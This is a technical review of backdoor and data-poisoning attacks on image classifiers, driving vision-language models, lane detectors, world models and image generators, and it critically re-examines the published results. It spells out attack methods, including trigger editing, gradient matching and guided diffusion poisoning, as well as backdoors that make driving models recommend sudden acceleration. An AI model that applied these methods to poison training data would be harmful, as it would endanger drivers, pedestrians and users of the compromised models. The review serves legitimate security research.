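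Adding more poison did little to raise the success rate of the generated ball trigger. The rate peaked at 95 percent with a poisoning ratio of 20 percent and was lowest, at 86 percent, with a ratio of 50 percent. For the edited triggers, doubling the ratio from 5 to 10 percent raised the success rate by about one percentage point for the ball and five for the book.

On real photographs, the four classifiers trained on edited datasets had accuracies between 79 and 82 percent, while the ten trained on generated datasets had accuracies between 56 and 64 percent. The closest scores from the two groups were 14 points apart, so neither the choice of trigger nor the ratio removed the loss of accuracy from generating the data.

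### Trigger size and the variety of books

Yang and colleagues attribute generation's higher success rates mainly to its larger triggers. They say the book trigger did worse on real photographs because books vary in colour and thickness, while tennis balls look much the same, so a real book is less likely to resemble the ones in the training pictures.

They compare the book with the earrings in earlier work, which also varied in shape and size and were a weak trigger. The comparison is doubtful because Wenger's team traced the earrings' weakness to their position away from the middle of the face.

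Trigger size cannot be the whole explanation either. The generated books were also larger than the edited ones, yet at a ratio of 10 percent they worked less well on real photographs. The same classifier responded to 97 percent of the generated test pictures containing a book, so it had learned the trigger, but in a form that did not carry over to real books. Stable Diffusion may have drawn books that looked too much alike, in which case a higher ratio would have helped by adding more kinds of book, although the experiment does not test this.

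### Dogs among the successes

Judging by the published percentages, Yang and colleagues appear to have counted photographs of dogs, the target class, in the real-photo success rates. They do not say so, and the following counts are reconstructed from the paper's tables.

All seven success rates for the ball are possible with a total of 601 photographs, but none is possible with the 442 photographs of a ball without a dog. For example, the generated ball's 91.51 percent equals 550 out of 601. With 442 photographs, 404 successes would give 91.40 percent and 405 would give 91.63 percent.

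For the book, six of the seven rates fit a total of 287. The seventh, 66.47 percent for edited books at a ratio of 5 percent, does not, and may be a misprint. None of the seven fits a total of 247, the number of photographs without a dog.

The totals of 601 and 287 are each five short of the full sets. The real-photo accuracies are consistent with 327 photographs, also five short of the 332 in the paper, so the evaluation may have missed one photograph per class. The dogs must also count as successes, at least in the ball photographs, because all seven rates for the ball are above 80 percent. If the total included the dogs but the successes did not, none of those rates could exceed about 73 percent.

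A perfect classifier with no backdoor would therefore score about 27 percent on the ball photographs and 15 percent on the book photographs, just by recognising the dogs. To remove the dogs, let s be the published success rate, N the number of photographs and d the number of dogs among them. If the classifier labelled every dog "dog", its success rate on the other four classes is

corrected rate = (s · N − d) / (N − d)

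For the edited ball at a ratio of 10 percent, s · N is 491 and d is 164, so the corrected rate is 327 / 437, or about 75 percent.

| Trigger and method, at a ratio of 10% | Published real-photo success rate | Reconstructed rate without dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, editing | 81.70% | about 75% |
| Ball, generation | 91.51% | about 88% |
| Book, editing | 71.08% | about 66% |
| Book, generation | 57.84% | about 50% |

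The correction lowers all four rates and slightly widens both gaps, but the order stays the same. It also removes an oddity in the published results, where the edited ball seemed to work better on real photographs than on edited pictures.

If a classifier missed some of the dogs, more of its successes came from the other classes, and its true rate is higher than the table shows. This is more likely with generation, whose classifiers made more mistakes on real photographs. But generation would match editing on the book only if its classifier missed 38 of the 45 dogs and the editing classifier missed none.

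### "Dog" labels without a trigger

The corrected rates still include ordinary mistakes. A classifier that often mistakes chairs for dogs will sometimes do so when a book is on the chair, and the photograph then counts as a successful attack. Yang and colleagues do not report how often their classifiers labelled other objects "dog" without the trigger, or how often a classifier trained only on clean data did so with the trigger in view.

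The real-photo accuracies set an upper limit on such mistakes. At a ratio of 10 percent, the classifier trained on generated books mislabelled 127 of the 327 real photographs without a trigger. About 238 of the 327 show something other than a dog. If all 127 mistakes were non-dogs labelled "dog", the classifier gave that label to 53 percent of the non-dog photographs with no book present. This is slightly more than its corrected success rate of 50 percent, so the published numbers do not show whether the book had any effect at this ratio.

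That worst case is unlikely. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes, only about 10 percent of the other objects would get the label "dog". Yang and colleagues also made heat maps of the image areas that most influenced the classifiers, and in a few photographs these areas covered the book.

The worst case is 57 percent for the generated ball and 29 percent for each edited trigger. These figures are well below the corrected success rates of 88, 75 and 66 percent, so the classifiers almost certainly responded to the trigger in all three cases, as long as the photographs with and without it are otherwise similar.

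Ordinary mistakes could still account for part of generation's lead over editing with the ball. If they were spread evenly, they would add about 10 points to generation's success rate and about 5 to editing's. Subtracting them would reduce the lead from 13.5 to about 8.5 points.

A high poisoning ratio may add to this effect, because a classifier that is unsure about a photograph tends to choose the most common label. In the example with 18,750 generated pictures, the share of the whole dataset labeled "dog" rises from 30 percent at a poisoning ratio of 10 percent to 70 percent at a ratio of 50 percent. But both success rates fell when the ratio rose from 40 to 50 percent, so this tendency cannot have been the main influence in that range.

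### Clean accuracy on generated pictures

Clean accuracy was more than 99 percent for generation and 93 to 95 percent for editing, probably because the two methods were tested on different pictures. Yang and colleagues describe the test set as the ImageNet pictures. The four accuracies for editing are consistent with a total of 750 pictures, but several of those for generation are not. An accuracy of 99.57 percent, for example, would mean that 746.8 of the 750 pictures were labelled correctly.

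All ten clean accuracies and all ten attack success rates for generation fit a total of 3,000. The team most likely tested these classifiers on 3,000 generated pictures. This too is an inference, but a classifier trained only on generated pictures would be unlikely to recognise 99.6 percent of ImageNet photographs when classifiers trained on ImageNet itself recognised about 94 percent.

Real-photo accuracy is on average 14 points lower than clean accuracy for editing and 40 points lower for generation. Yang and colleagues suspect that the drop for editing comes from differences between ImageNet pictures and their own photographs. They relate the drop for generation to the diversity of the generated pictures.

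If the reconstruction is right, the larger drop reflects both the change from generated to real pictures and the change from ImageNet to the team's own photographs. Subtracting the 14 points leaves roughly 26 for the change from generated to real. This estimate is crude because the two effects may not add up. Testing the same classifiers on the 750 ImageNet pictures would have directly measured the drop from generated to real pictures.

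### Differences that the experiment did not control

The comparison is realistic for choosing between two complete attacks, since a label-only attacker has to generate the clean pictures too. It is less useful for telling whether edited or generated poison works better, because the clean pictures also differ between the two attacks.

The size of the trigger also differed between the two methods. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much of each picture the ball or book filled, so it is unknown how much of generation's lead with the ball would remain if both methods produced balls of equal size. The editor may also have left out the trigger more often than Stable Diffusion did, which would have lowered editing's effective poisoning ratio.

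The comparison between the ball and the book has a similar weakness. The team added balls to randomly chosen pictures, but books only where LLaVA had suggested one. The edited books therefore appeared in a narrower range of scenes, which may partly explain their lower success rate.

Finally, each result comes from a single classifier. Two networks trained on the same data differ slightly because training starts from random values and takes the pictures in random order. The generated ball's success rate fell by 8.5 points between ratios of 20 and 50 percent, nearly as much as the 9.8-point difference between editing and generation. Without repeated runs, readers cannot tell how much of either difference is random. The accuracy gap is less likely to be random because it appears in all fourteen results.

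### Newer generators

Yang and colleagues first posted the paper on 6 December 2023 and last revised it in March 2024. InstructDiffusion and the version of Stable Diffusion they used are far behind current systems.

*An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared InstructDiffusion with newer editors. One task was to change the number of objects in a picture, for example by adding two apples, and a vision-language model counted the objects afterward. InstructDiffusion got 15 percent of these edits right, against 50 percent for FLUX.1 Kontext and 65 percent for Qwen-Image, both from 2025. Adding a single ball is probably easier than some of these edits, but the result suggests that a newer editor would leave far fewer poisoned pictures without a trigger.

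Ma and colleagues also measured how similar the rest of the picture remained after an edit, with higher scores being better. The older InstructDiffusion scored 66, while the newer Qwen-Image and FLUX.1 Kontext scored 71 and 53. An attacker who switched to a newer editor might therefore get more triggers but also more unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture.

Even these 2025 models are no longer the best. Arena (2026), a website that ranks models by users' votes, listed 64 image editors on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst ranked first, and the three versions of FLUX.1 Kontext ranked between 55th and 58th. The highest-ranked open model was Qwen-Image-2.1, a successor to the model in the benchmark.

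A newer text-to-image model would not necessarily improve the generated datasets. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on newer generators' pictures performed worse, and the same decline appeared in object detection. Average precision, which measures how well a detector finds and locates objects, was 20.2 after training on real pictures, 11.9 with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 3.1 with pictures from the newer Qwen-Image.

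*Fast and Useful* (2026) tries to solve this problem for distilled generators, which are faster versions that need only a few denoising steps. It adapts existing ones so that their pictures are more useful for training classifiers. An attacker with an adapted generator might lose less accuracy than Yang and colleagues did, but their experiment doesn't show how the backdoor would change.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

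The most informative addition would be to combine each kind of poison with each kind of clean picture. Yang and colleagues tested two of the four combinations:

| Clean pictures | Edited poison | Generated poison |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Tested | Not tested |
| Generated | Not tested | Tested |

Let S be the real-photo success rate, with the first letter after it for the clean pictures (R for real, G for generated) and the second for the poison (E for edited, G for generated). The effect of changing the poison, averaged over both kinds of clean picture, is

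P = ½ · [ (S_RG − S_RE) + (S_GG − S_GE) ]

and the effect of changing the clean pictures, averaged over both kinds of poison, is

C = ½ · [ (S_GE − S_RE) + (S_GG − S_RG) ]

Adding the two gives P + C = S_GG − S_RE, the only difference the published results contain. For the ball at a ratio of 10 percent, this difference is 9.8 points. That result is equally consistent with generated poison adding 15 points while generated clean pictures took away about 5, and with the poison taking away 5 while the clean pictures added about 15.

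The same model should make both kinds of poison, so that differences between two models do not affect the result. This was difficult in 2023 but is now easy. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) and the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) each describe a model that both generates and edits pictures, and OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) presents a commercial system that does both. An open model would be better because other researchers could repeat the work with the same version.

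Researchers would also need to match trigger size between the edited and generated pictures. They could measure the share of each picture that the ball fills, then select pictures from both sets with the same range of sizes. Repeating the experiment with small and large balls would show how much size matters. Checking that every poisoned picture contains the trigger would keep the actual poisoning ratio equal to the intended one.

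With four combinations, two trigger objects, two sizes, three poisoning ratios and five training runs of each, the experiment needs 240 classifiers, which is feasible with a network as small as ResNet-18. The experiment also needs classifiers trained without poison as a baseline.

For the test, researchers could photograph each cat, bag, bottle and chair twice, once with the trigger and once without, and leave out the dogs. The measure of the backdoor would be the rise in "dog" labels when the trigger is present:

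effect of the trigger = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ] − Pr[ f(x) = t ], for pictures with y ≠ t

where T(x) is the photograph with the real object in the scene. A classifier that mistakes many chairs for dogs would then gain nothing from those mistakes.

Training more classifiers on real photographs of the trigger would show how close either method comes to matching them. Public collections may already contain enough suitable pictures for some pairs of objects, such as books on chairs, as Wenger and colleagues found. For other pairs, researchers would have to take the photographs, as Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) did for faces and animals in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*.

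## Edited poison for driving systems and image generators

To poison a classifier with dirty labels, an attacker only has to replace one class name with another. Other models learn from richer annotations, such as written answers for a driving assistant, coordinates of painted lines for a lane detector, or captions for an image generator. An attacker who poisons such data has to choose what to falsify in place of the class name and keep the rest of the annotation consistent with the edited picture.

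### Answers that recommend a dangerous action

Some experimental driving systems show camera pictures to a vision-language model and ask what the car should do, and other software turns the written answer into control signals. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in two general-purpose models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, for use in such a system. Their attack, BadVLMDriver, starts with 3,000 front-camera pictures from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and uses a version of InstructPix2Pix to add a traffic cone, balloon, football, rose or fire hydrant to each picture.

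The clean model then answered the driving question for each edited picture, so the answer fitted the scene. A separate language model rewrote this answer to recommend sudden braking or acceleration and left the other words unchanged. The poisoned answers therefore differ from picture to picture, as ordinary answers do.

This variety kept the backdoor from activating without its trigger. When Ni and colleagues used a fixed sentence instead, attack success rose to at least 95 percent. But the model also recommended the dangerous action for 35 to 83 percent of ordinary pictures, compared with about 1 percent or fewer with rewritten answers. The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted to the fixed sentence.

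They also trained on the original of every edited picture, together with the clean model's answer to it. The training loss combines the two kinds of example:

loss = −α · Σ log p(poisoned answer | edited picture) − (1 − α) · Σ log p(clean answer | original picture)

Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer, and α sets the balance between learning the backdoor and keeping normal behaviour. When the researchers left out the clean examples, the model recommended the dangerous action for 96 to 100 percent of ordinary pictures, which anyone who tried it would notice. The attack therefore needs clean examples, but they may not have to be the originals of the edited pictures, because the test only compared matched clean examples with none at all.

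On held-out driving pictures with edited objects, the attack succeeded 58 to 90 percent of the time with LLaVA-1.5 and 57 to 79 percent with MiniGPT-4, depending on the object and the action. At most 3.7 percent of pictures without the object triggered the attack. LLaVA's scores on two general question-answering tests fell by less than half a point.

The researchers then tested LLaVA on photographs of real objects. The model recommended sudden acceleration in 92 of 100 photographs of people holding a balloon, the trigger for that attack. The paper does not report how often it did so in similar photographs of people without a balloon.

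The results for the cone and the football are less reliable because they rest on 25 photographs each. One of these rates, 65 percent, is impossible with one answer per photograph, since 16 successes would give 64 percent and 17 would give 68. The paper also gives two different success rates, 89.5 and 83.3 percent, for the balloon paired with sudden acceleration on edited pictures, so small differences between its results mean little.

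The attacker in this study supplies the finished model, and so chooses the training examples, their pairing and the value of α. Someone who can only add poisoned examples to another company's data controls none of these, and the company may add far more clean data. The 92 percent result is good evidence that edited balloons can teach a model to react to real ones, but weak evidence that the attack would still work if someone else trained the model.

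### Graffiti and a change of language

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, combined an edited picture with a translated question. They used Stable Diffusion to inpaint graffiti onto surfaces such as walls and barriers in nuScenes pictures, and translated the question from English into Chinese. A mask protected vehicles and pedestrians from the edits, since the correct answer may depend on them. The backdoor is meant to activate only when both the graffiti and the Chinese question are present, and the model then starts its answer with a fixed phrase. *Phantasia* (2026), a paper on similar models, points out that text filters can easily find such phrases.

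The paper describes the attack as data poisoning, but its method also specifies how the model is fine-tuned and how much weight the poisoned examples get. An attacker who only supplies data could not control either.

The researchers attacked a smaller and a larger version of a driving model and poisoned 2.5, 5 or 10 percent of the data. With both parts of the trigger, attack success rose from 75 percent at the lowest ratio to 100 percent at the highest on both versions. They also trained models with only one part of the trigger. These are the average success rates over the three ratios:

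| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 30% | 12% |
| Chinese question only | 85% | 95% |
| Both | 87% | 90% |

The change of language accounts for nearly all of the effect. All the individual success rates are multiples of 5 percent, which suggests about 20 test cases with the trigger. If so, the last two rows differ by one answer out of 60 for the smaller model and three out of 60 for the larger one.

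Wang, Liang and colleagues argue that the graffiti is still useful because it prevents false activations. On the smaller model, the average false positive rate was 0.19 percent with the graffiti and the Chinese question together, and 0.36 percent with the Chinese question alone. But the whole difference comes from one ratio, where the rates were zero and 0.53 percent. A single error in 190 clean cases would give a rate of 0.53 percent.

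A more informative test would ask the fully poisoned model a question in Chinese about a street without graffiti, but the paper reports no such test. If the language alone can activate the backdoor, any passenger who speaks Chinese could do so by accident. The researchers also did not test real graffiti, so the study is weak evidence that edited pictures can train a model to respond to physical triggers.

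They report that the poison improved the model's ordinary answers. The model's score rose on BLEU-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, but its scores on two of the other six measures of text quality fell at every poisoning ratio.

### Lanes that move or disappear

A lane detector outputs a list of points for each lane and a value for whether that lane exists. The attacker in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* falsifies these in the training annotations by moving every lane 60 pixels sideways, rotating the lanes by nine degrees, or deleting them. The trigger is a patch of mud or a traffic cone on the road. The attacker needs the training set and must know which detector the victim will use, because the best place for the trigger depends on the detector.

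To find that place, a segmentation model marks the road, and a sliding window proposes 100 to 400 positions on it. The attacker then runs the picture through a trained detector of the same type and calculates a heat map:

M(i, j) = Σₖ |∂L / ∂x(i, j, k)|

Here x(i, j, k) is the value of colour channel k at pixel (i, j), and L is the detector's loss. M is large where a small change to the pixel would change the loss a lot, and the attacker picks the window with the highest values of M. For attacks that delete lanes, L is only the part of the loss that concerns whether a lane exists. For attacks that move or rotate lanes, it is the part that concerns their position. The best window in a picture can therefore differ between attacks.

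A masked diffusion editor fills the chosen window with mud or a cone. Because the editor can also alter the area around the mask, the researchers added two penalties to the denoising process, one for changes to the lane markings and one for changes to the surrounding scene. Without these penalties, some markings came out deformed and some vehicles incomplete. A deformed marking would look suspicious and would no longer match the coordinates the attacker uses to calculate the false ones.

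The researchers poisoned 10 percent of the data and tested four detectors on CULane, which shows mostly city traffic, and TuSimple, which shows highways. When the attack deletes lanes, the success rate is the share of lanes that disappear. For the other two attacks, it is the share of lane points within 20 pixels of the false position. A rotation hardly moves the points near its pivot, so even a clean detector would probably get some credit there. The table gives average success rates for the mud trigger, next to the best of four older attacks in each case:

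| Detector | CULane, best older attack | CULane, edited mud | TuSimple, best older attack | TuSimple, edited mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 63.7% | 76.4% | 89.5% | 90.8% |
| ADNet | 63.3% | 66.5% | 63.3% | 80.7% |
| SCNN | 67.1% | 70.7% | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| RESA | 69.1% | 73.4% | 92.3% | 95.4% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 10.87 points over earlier methods. The improvement over the best earlier attack in each of the eight comparisons averages about 6 points, and it is below 5 points in six of them. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most about three points.

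The heat map's benefit depends on the detector. On CULane with LaneATT, edited mud placed at random still succeeded 73 percent of the time on average, so most of the lead over older attacks came from the trigger. With RESA, random placement succeeded only 67 percent of the time, below the best older attack.

An attacker who guesses the wrong detector loses most of the heat map's advantage over random placement. When the researchers attacked RESA by moving the lanes, the attack succeeded 76.9 percent of the time with RESA's own heat map, 71.5 percent with LaneATT's, and 69.4 percent with random placement. Poisoning 1 percent of the data instead of 10 lowered success on LaneATT only from 74 to 64 percent.

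The researchers tested the attack physically with 100 pictures of real cones, taken on four closed roads by day and at night. The attack that moves lanes succeeded 57 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 74 percent with edited cones under various lighting. *BadDet+* (2026), a paper on object detectors, also notes that backdoors trained on synthetic triggers tend to work less well with physical ones. The cone test used only two types of cone and one detector.

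### A rider who vanishes from the forecast

A video world model predicts the next frames of a driving scene, and a separate module uses the model's internal representation of that future to plan the car's path. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked such a model by adding poisoned clips to its fine-tuning data. Their attacker cannot change the planning module, its training labels or the software in the car. Of the driving studies here, this one comes closest to ordinary data poisoning.

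Each clip has eight frames, and the model learns to predict the last four from the first four. The attacker adds an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet to the first four frames, adjusting the rider's size and position in each frame to show the approach. The last four frames stay unedited, with no rider. These real frames are already the wrong answer for the edited scene, so the attacker does not have to write a false annotation. The model learns from such clips that this rider disappears and leaves a clear road.

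With 5 percent of the clips poisoned, the rider was missing from all four predicted frames in 92.5 percent of tests. In 86.2 percent of all tests, the planned path also continued forward when the car should have yielded. A model fine-tuned on clean clips omitted the rider in 18.8 percent of tests and made both errors in 12.5 percent, so the poison accounts for most of the failures but not all. With 2.5 percent of the clips poisoned, both errors still occurred together in 70 percent of tests.

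The backdoor also responded to similar objects. The backdoored model omitted a rider in blue clothes from 34 percent of its predictions and a yellow bicycle from 40 percent. Shuai and colleagues do not report how often the clean model omitted these two, but it omitted the yellow-helmeted rider 18.8 percent of the time, which suggests that ordinary omissions explain only part of the effect.

They tested one trigger and one driving pipeline on recorded scenes. Unlike in a moving car, the planned path did not affect what the camera saw next, so the results do not show how often a car would hit the rider.

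### Logos without a trigger

In *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), Jang, Choi and colleagues edited logos into the pictures of a dataset for training image generators and left the captions unchanged. The attacker publishes the dataset and has no access to the user's model or training. If a user fine-tunes a model on the dataset and then asks for a backpack on a sunny hill, the backpack may have the logo on it.

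If the same object keeps appearing in training pictures whose captions never mention it, the generator has no particular word to associate with the object and can learn it as part of how pictures generally look. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on pictures of a toy in various places and styles, and the model then also put the toy into pictures of other subjects, such as a campfire.

To insert a logo, they first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL to draw it. The model then made slight changes to each picture until the logo appeared, showing where it would fit. A detector located the logo, and an inpainting step drew it at the same place in the original picture, matching the picture's style. This method looks for a place where the editor can draw the logo convincingly, whereas the lane attack puts its trigger where the victim's model is most sensitive. The method often fails on plain pictures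 such as snowfields, where a logo stands out.

This is data poisoning, but it does not create a triggered backdoor, because the logo can appear in response to any ordinary description and there is no condition under which the model behaves like a clean one. Users can see the effect in everyday use, so the attack depends on people overlooking the logo or not minding it.

For comparison, Jang and colleagues also built versions with a trigger. In one, only the captions of pictures with the logo contained a common phrase about image quality. In the other, the logo appeared only in pictures of backpacks. The table shows how many of the generated pictures contained the logo after fine-tuning on pictures made by Midjourney, a commercial image generator:

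| Poisoning ratio | No trigger | Quality phrase as trigger | "Backpack" as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | – | – |

Poisoning 5 percent of the training pictures with a trigger worked about as well as poisoning all of them without one. Every clean picture trains the model to leave the logo out when there is no trigger, but few clean pictures match the trigger words when there is one, so little of the training data counteracts the logo. If a user mixed a fully poisoned dataset without a trigger with three times as many clean pictures, the poisoning ratio would fall to 25 percent. At that ratio, only about one in ten generated pictures had the logo.

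People who looked through a mix of 25 poisoned and 25 original pictures rarely marked the edited ones as manipulated, but they easily spotted logos that the researchers had pasted in at random. The logos also spread to new models fine-tuned on a poisoned model's pictures. When the poisoned model drew the logo in 51 percent of its pictures, the new model drew it in 43 percent. When the poisoned model's rate was 18 percent, the new model's was 7 percent.

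Sun, Rajan and colleagues later spread logos through a tampered generator instead of a dataset (*Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, 2026).

### Why these studies edit instead of generating

A generated street scene has no lane coordinates, no recording of what happened next and no human-written questions and answers. An attacker who edits an existing scene that comes with this data can keep most of it and falsify only the part the attack needs to change, provided the edit leaves the rest of the picture intact.

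| Study | What the attacker falsifies | What the edit must preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | The recommended action in a written answer | The rest of the scene, so that the original can serve as a clean counterpart |
| Wang, Liang and colleagues | The start of a written answer | Vehicles, pedestrians and anything else the answer refers to |
| *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* | Lane coordinates, or whether lanes exist | The visible lane markings |
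| Shuai and colleagues | Nothing in the target frames | The street and traffic, which must lead into the real next frames |
| Jang and colleagues | Nothing in the caption | Everything the caption describes, and the style of the picture |

Editing makes the most sense for the world model, because the first four frames have to show the same street as the last four, with the same camera motion. An attacker could generate all eight frames, but the result would depend on how well a video generator imitates real traffic. For lane detection, the attacker could generate road images and mark the lanes by hand or with another detector, which would add work and errors.

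Ni and colleagues had less need to edit, because their clean model writes the answers itself and could describe a generated street just as well. They chose editing because placing real objects in many scenes and photographing them would be expensive, but that is only a reason to avoid photography, not generation. The main advantage of editing for them is that it produces pairs of images that differ in little except the trigger.

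Some attacks on image generators also use generated pictures instead of edited ones. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025), the researchers generated pictures with a Nike logo and tied the logo to a trigger word in the captions. Generation is convenient because the prompt that produces a picture can also serve as its caption once the attacker removes the mention of the brand.

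Another alternative is to collect existing photographs. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers took 125 pictures of Pepsi from a web search, duplicated them to make 500, and mixed them with a general set of 100,000 captioned pictures. After ten rounds of fine-tuning, 54.8 percent of the generated pictures had a clearly recognisable Pepsi logo. This works for a famous brand, but a new logo has no such supply of photographs. Jang and colleagues wanted a method that works for any logo. In their scenario, victims download a dataset for the quality or style of its pictures, so the attacker has a reason to keep those pictures.

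None of the five studies in the table tested generated poison on the same task. Their designs show why editing is convenient, but without that comparison it is unclear how much weaker or stronger an attack with generated scenes would be.

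## Generated poison with correct labels

Wrong labels make dirty-label poison easy to find, even when the pictures are convincing. Clean-label poison is labelled correctly, but just adding a ball to pictures of dogs hardly works, because the network can already recognise the dog. When Dao and colleagues tried this with four objects, the attack success rate never exceeded 0.1 percent.

Turner and colleagues avoided this problem by making the dog harder to recognise. A later family of attacks, which includes Sleeper Agent, keeps the trigger out of the training pictures. The attacker alters some pictures of dogs so slightly that they still look ordinary. A network that trains on them will then label a picture of a cat as a dog if the picture contains the trigger.

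### Gradient matching

For each training picture, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which the loss would rise fastest, and moves the network's weights slightly the opposite way. Training on pictures of cats with the trigger and the label "dog" would move the weights towards the backdoor, but the attacker doesn't want to publish mislabelled pictures. Gradient matching instead uses correctly labelled pictures of dogs that have similar gradients.

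Let A be the loss on a handful of cats with the trigger under the false label "dog". The attacker adds a small change δᵢ to each dog picture xᵢ, keeps its true label yᵢ, and searches for the changes that minimise

O = 1 − (1/N) · Σᵢ cos( ∇L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), ∇A )

Here N is the number of poisoned pictures, L is the ordinary training loss, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The function cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

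Suppose a network has only two weights and ∇A is (3, 4). An unaltered dog picture has the gradient (4, −3). Its dot product with ∇A is 12 − 12 = 0, so training on this picture does not help create the backdoor, and O is 1. The attacker alters the picture until its gradient is (4, 3). The cosine is now (12 + 12) / (5 · 5) = 0.96, and O falls to 0.04. If the victim's training takes a step of size 0.01 against this gradient, A falls by about 0.01 · 24 = 0.24, although the network has trained only on a dog picture labelled "dog".

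The formula compares the directions of gradients and ignores their magnitudes. An image with a small gradient barely changes the weights, even if its direction matches well, so Sleeper Agent starts from images with large gradients.

Gradients also depend on the model's current weights, and the attacker cannot see the victim's weights. The attacker therefore calculates the gradients on a surrogate, a classifier of their own that should resemble the victim's. The more the two classifiers differ, the weaker the attack gets.

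### Guided Diffusion Poisoning

Sleeper Agent can choose only from existing pictures, and in the standard test it can change each colour value (0 to 255) by at most 16. For some pictures, no change within that limit brings their gradient close to the attacker's. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* proposes generating better starting pictures with a three-stage method called Guided Diffusion Poisoning (GDP).

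In the first stage, a diffusion model generates pictures of the target class. A classifier cannot judge a half-finished, noisy picture well, so at each step the sampler estimates what the finished picture would look like:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

This is the noise formula from the start of the report solved for x₀. If a pixel has the value 0.7, the predicted noise is 0.5 and ᾱₜ is 0.64, the estimate is (0.7 − 0.6 · 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.5. The method then scores the estimate in two ways and adds the results to the noise prediction:

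ε̃ = ε̂(xₜ, t) + s₁ · ∇L(x̂₀, y) + s₂ · ∇O(x̂₀)

The gradients are with respect to the picture xₜ. Because the sampler removes the predicted noise, adding a loss's gradient to the prediction moves the picture in the direction that lowers that loss. The first added term keeps the picture recognisable as a dog, and the second makes it more effective as poison.

The second weight, s₂, has to be very low. Stronger guidance would damage the picture or push it towards another class, making the label incorrect. The researchers also matched each picture's gradient separately instead of matching the batch average, which improved image quality.

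In the second stage, Sleeper Agent perturbs the generated pictures within the usual limit. In the third, the attacker selects the pictures with the lowest poisoning loss and replaces randomly chosen pictures of the same class with them, so the dataset stays the same size. The third stage is wasteful because the attacker has to generate and perturb many more pictures than the attack uses.

### Attack results

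In a test on CIFAR-10, GDP used a small random patch as the trigger. The patch was meant to affect only one class, so a patch that makes the model label cats as dogs need not change how it labels trucks. With 25 poisoned images among 50,000, GDP's attack succeeded 35.28 percent of the time, compared with 13.44 percent for Sleeper Agent. With 50, the rates were 47.71 and 29.11 percent, so GDP did better with 25 poisoned images than Sleeper Agent did with 50. The method of Turner and colleagues succeeded less than 1 percent of the time with either number, so the model's ordinary classification errors probably explain very little of GDP's success. Clean accuracy was about 92 percent with and without the poison.

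The attack still needed the perturbation when it started from generated pictures. Lowering the perturbation limit from 16 levels to 12 reduced the success rate with 50 pictures to 25.58 percent, and lowering it to 8 reduced the rate to 12.89 percent. GDP did nearly twice as well as Sleeper Agent at each limit. On ImageNet, GDP succeeded 14 percent of the time with 100 poisoned pictures, compared with 3.5 percent for Sleeper Agent.

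The same approach works for targeted poisoning, which makes a network misclassify one test picture and needs no trigger. With 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, GDP succeeded in 70 percent of trials, compared with 20 percent for Witches' Brew, the attack that introduced gradient matching. There were only ten trials, so a single trial changes the success rate by ten points.

In all these results, the attacker knows what type of network the victim uses. The next table shows results for 50 poisoned pictures when the victim used a different type. The attacker used a ResNet-18 surrogate in the first two columns of results and a group of six surrogates in the last.

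| Victim's network | Sleeper Agent | GDP | GDP, six surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 29.11% | 47.71% | 24.16% |
| ResNet-34 | 15.74% | 39.64% | – |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9.20% | 13.24% | 14.65% |
| VGG11 | 11.20% | 12.62% | 19.30% |

GDP kept most of its effectiveness on ResNet-34, a deeper version of the surrogate, but had only a small lead on the two unrelated networks. Using six surrogates raised the success rate on VGG11 but halved it on ResNet-18. The six were two each of ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and VGG11, so this test did not include a network unknown to the attacker.

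To check the labels, the researchers mixed 500 generated pictures with 500 real ones from CIFAR-10 and asked people to sort them into the ten classes without telling them which were generated. People chose the labelled class for 96.8 percent of the generated pictures and 93 percent of the real ones. The generated pictures were probably easier to classify because the guidance favoured clear examples of the class. An inspector who looks only for wrong labels would find nothing unusual. But the participants saw the pictures before they were perturbed, and nobody asked them whether anything looked suspicious.

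### New pictures, old data

GDP makes every poisoned picture from noise, but the attacker still needs a diffusion model that produces pictures like the victim's. The researchers say that training it takes all or a large part of the training set. The attacker also needs a surrogate classifier that resembles the victim's, and a few pictures from the class to be misclassified, to which the attacker adds the trigger.

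In their experiments, the researchers used diffusion models that others had already trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attacker who targets a well-known dataset could do the same. But an attacker who targets a hospital's private scans without having access to them has no such model to download and no good way to train one.

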